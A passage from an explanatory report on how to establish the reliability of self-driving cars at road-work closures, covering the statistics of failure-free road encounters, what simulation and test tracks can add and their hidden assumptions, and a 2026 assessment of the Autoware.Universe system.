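A smaller trial can still rule out high failure rates. At a rate of 1 entry per 360 encounters, 3,000 encounters would produce about eight entries on average, and the chance of seeing none would be about 1 in 4,000. If that was the true rate in the autumn, a supervised trial of 3,000 encounters before passengers returned would almost certainly have shown that the June remedy was inadequate.

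### What simulation can add

Simulation and test tracks can reduce the number of road encounters needed by concentrating on the closures where a car is most likely to fail. Suppose that 1 per cent of closures are hard, for example because a truck hides the taper, and that the car never fails at the others. The overall rate is then

p = 0.01 × p(hard)

To show that p is below 1 in 100,000, the developer only has to show that p(hard) is below 1 in 1,000. That takes 3,000 failure-free encounters with hard closures instead of 300,000 with ordinary ones, and a simulator can run 3,000 scenes quickly.

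This saving assumes that hard closures are about 1 per cent of the total. If they were 5 per cent, the same 3,000 clean runs would only show an overall failure rate below 1 in 20,000. The saving also assumes that the car is reliable at the closures the developer classed as easy. Before April 2026, Waymo might have classed a signed, pre-planned ramp closure as easy.

The third assumption is that the car behaves in the simulator as it would on the road. Artificial tests can be easier than real ones, as they were for Lambert and Hays's map-change detectors. If a simulator draws every cone upright and clean, no number of runs will show how the car handles cones that are dirty or lying flat.

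A test track removes some of this doubt, because the car uses its own sensors to detect real cones. But a crew has to set up each closure by hand, so a track can cover far fewer layouts, and dense freeway traffic is hard to reproduce there.

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues combined the two methods to assess Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system. The system demonstrated 6 of 14 driving competencies and crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the average human rate. The tests also uncovered dangerous situations that the researchers had not known about. A system this weak fails so often that a short test is enough to reject it. Approving a good system is harder because most of the evidence is uneventful runs, and how informative those are depends on how realistic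 the simulator is.

A developer can check the simulator by having it predict how often the car will slow too late, choose the wrong lane or need a specialist to intervene at real closures. These lesser errors are more common than full entries, so a few thousand supervised encounters could show whether the predictions are right. If the simulator predicts 20 interventions and the specialists record 60, it probably underestimates full entries too.
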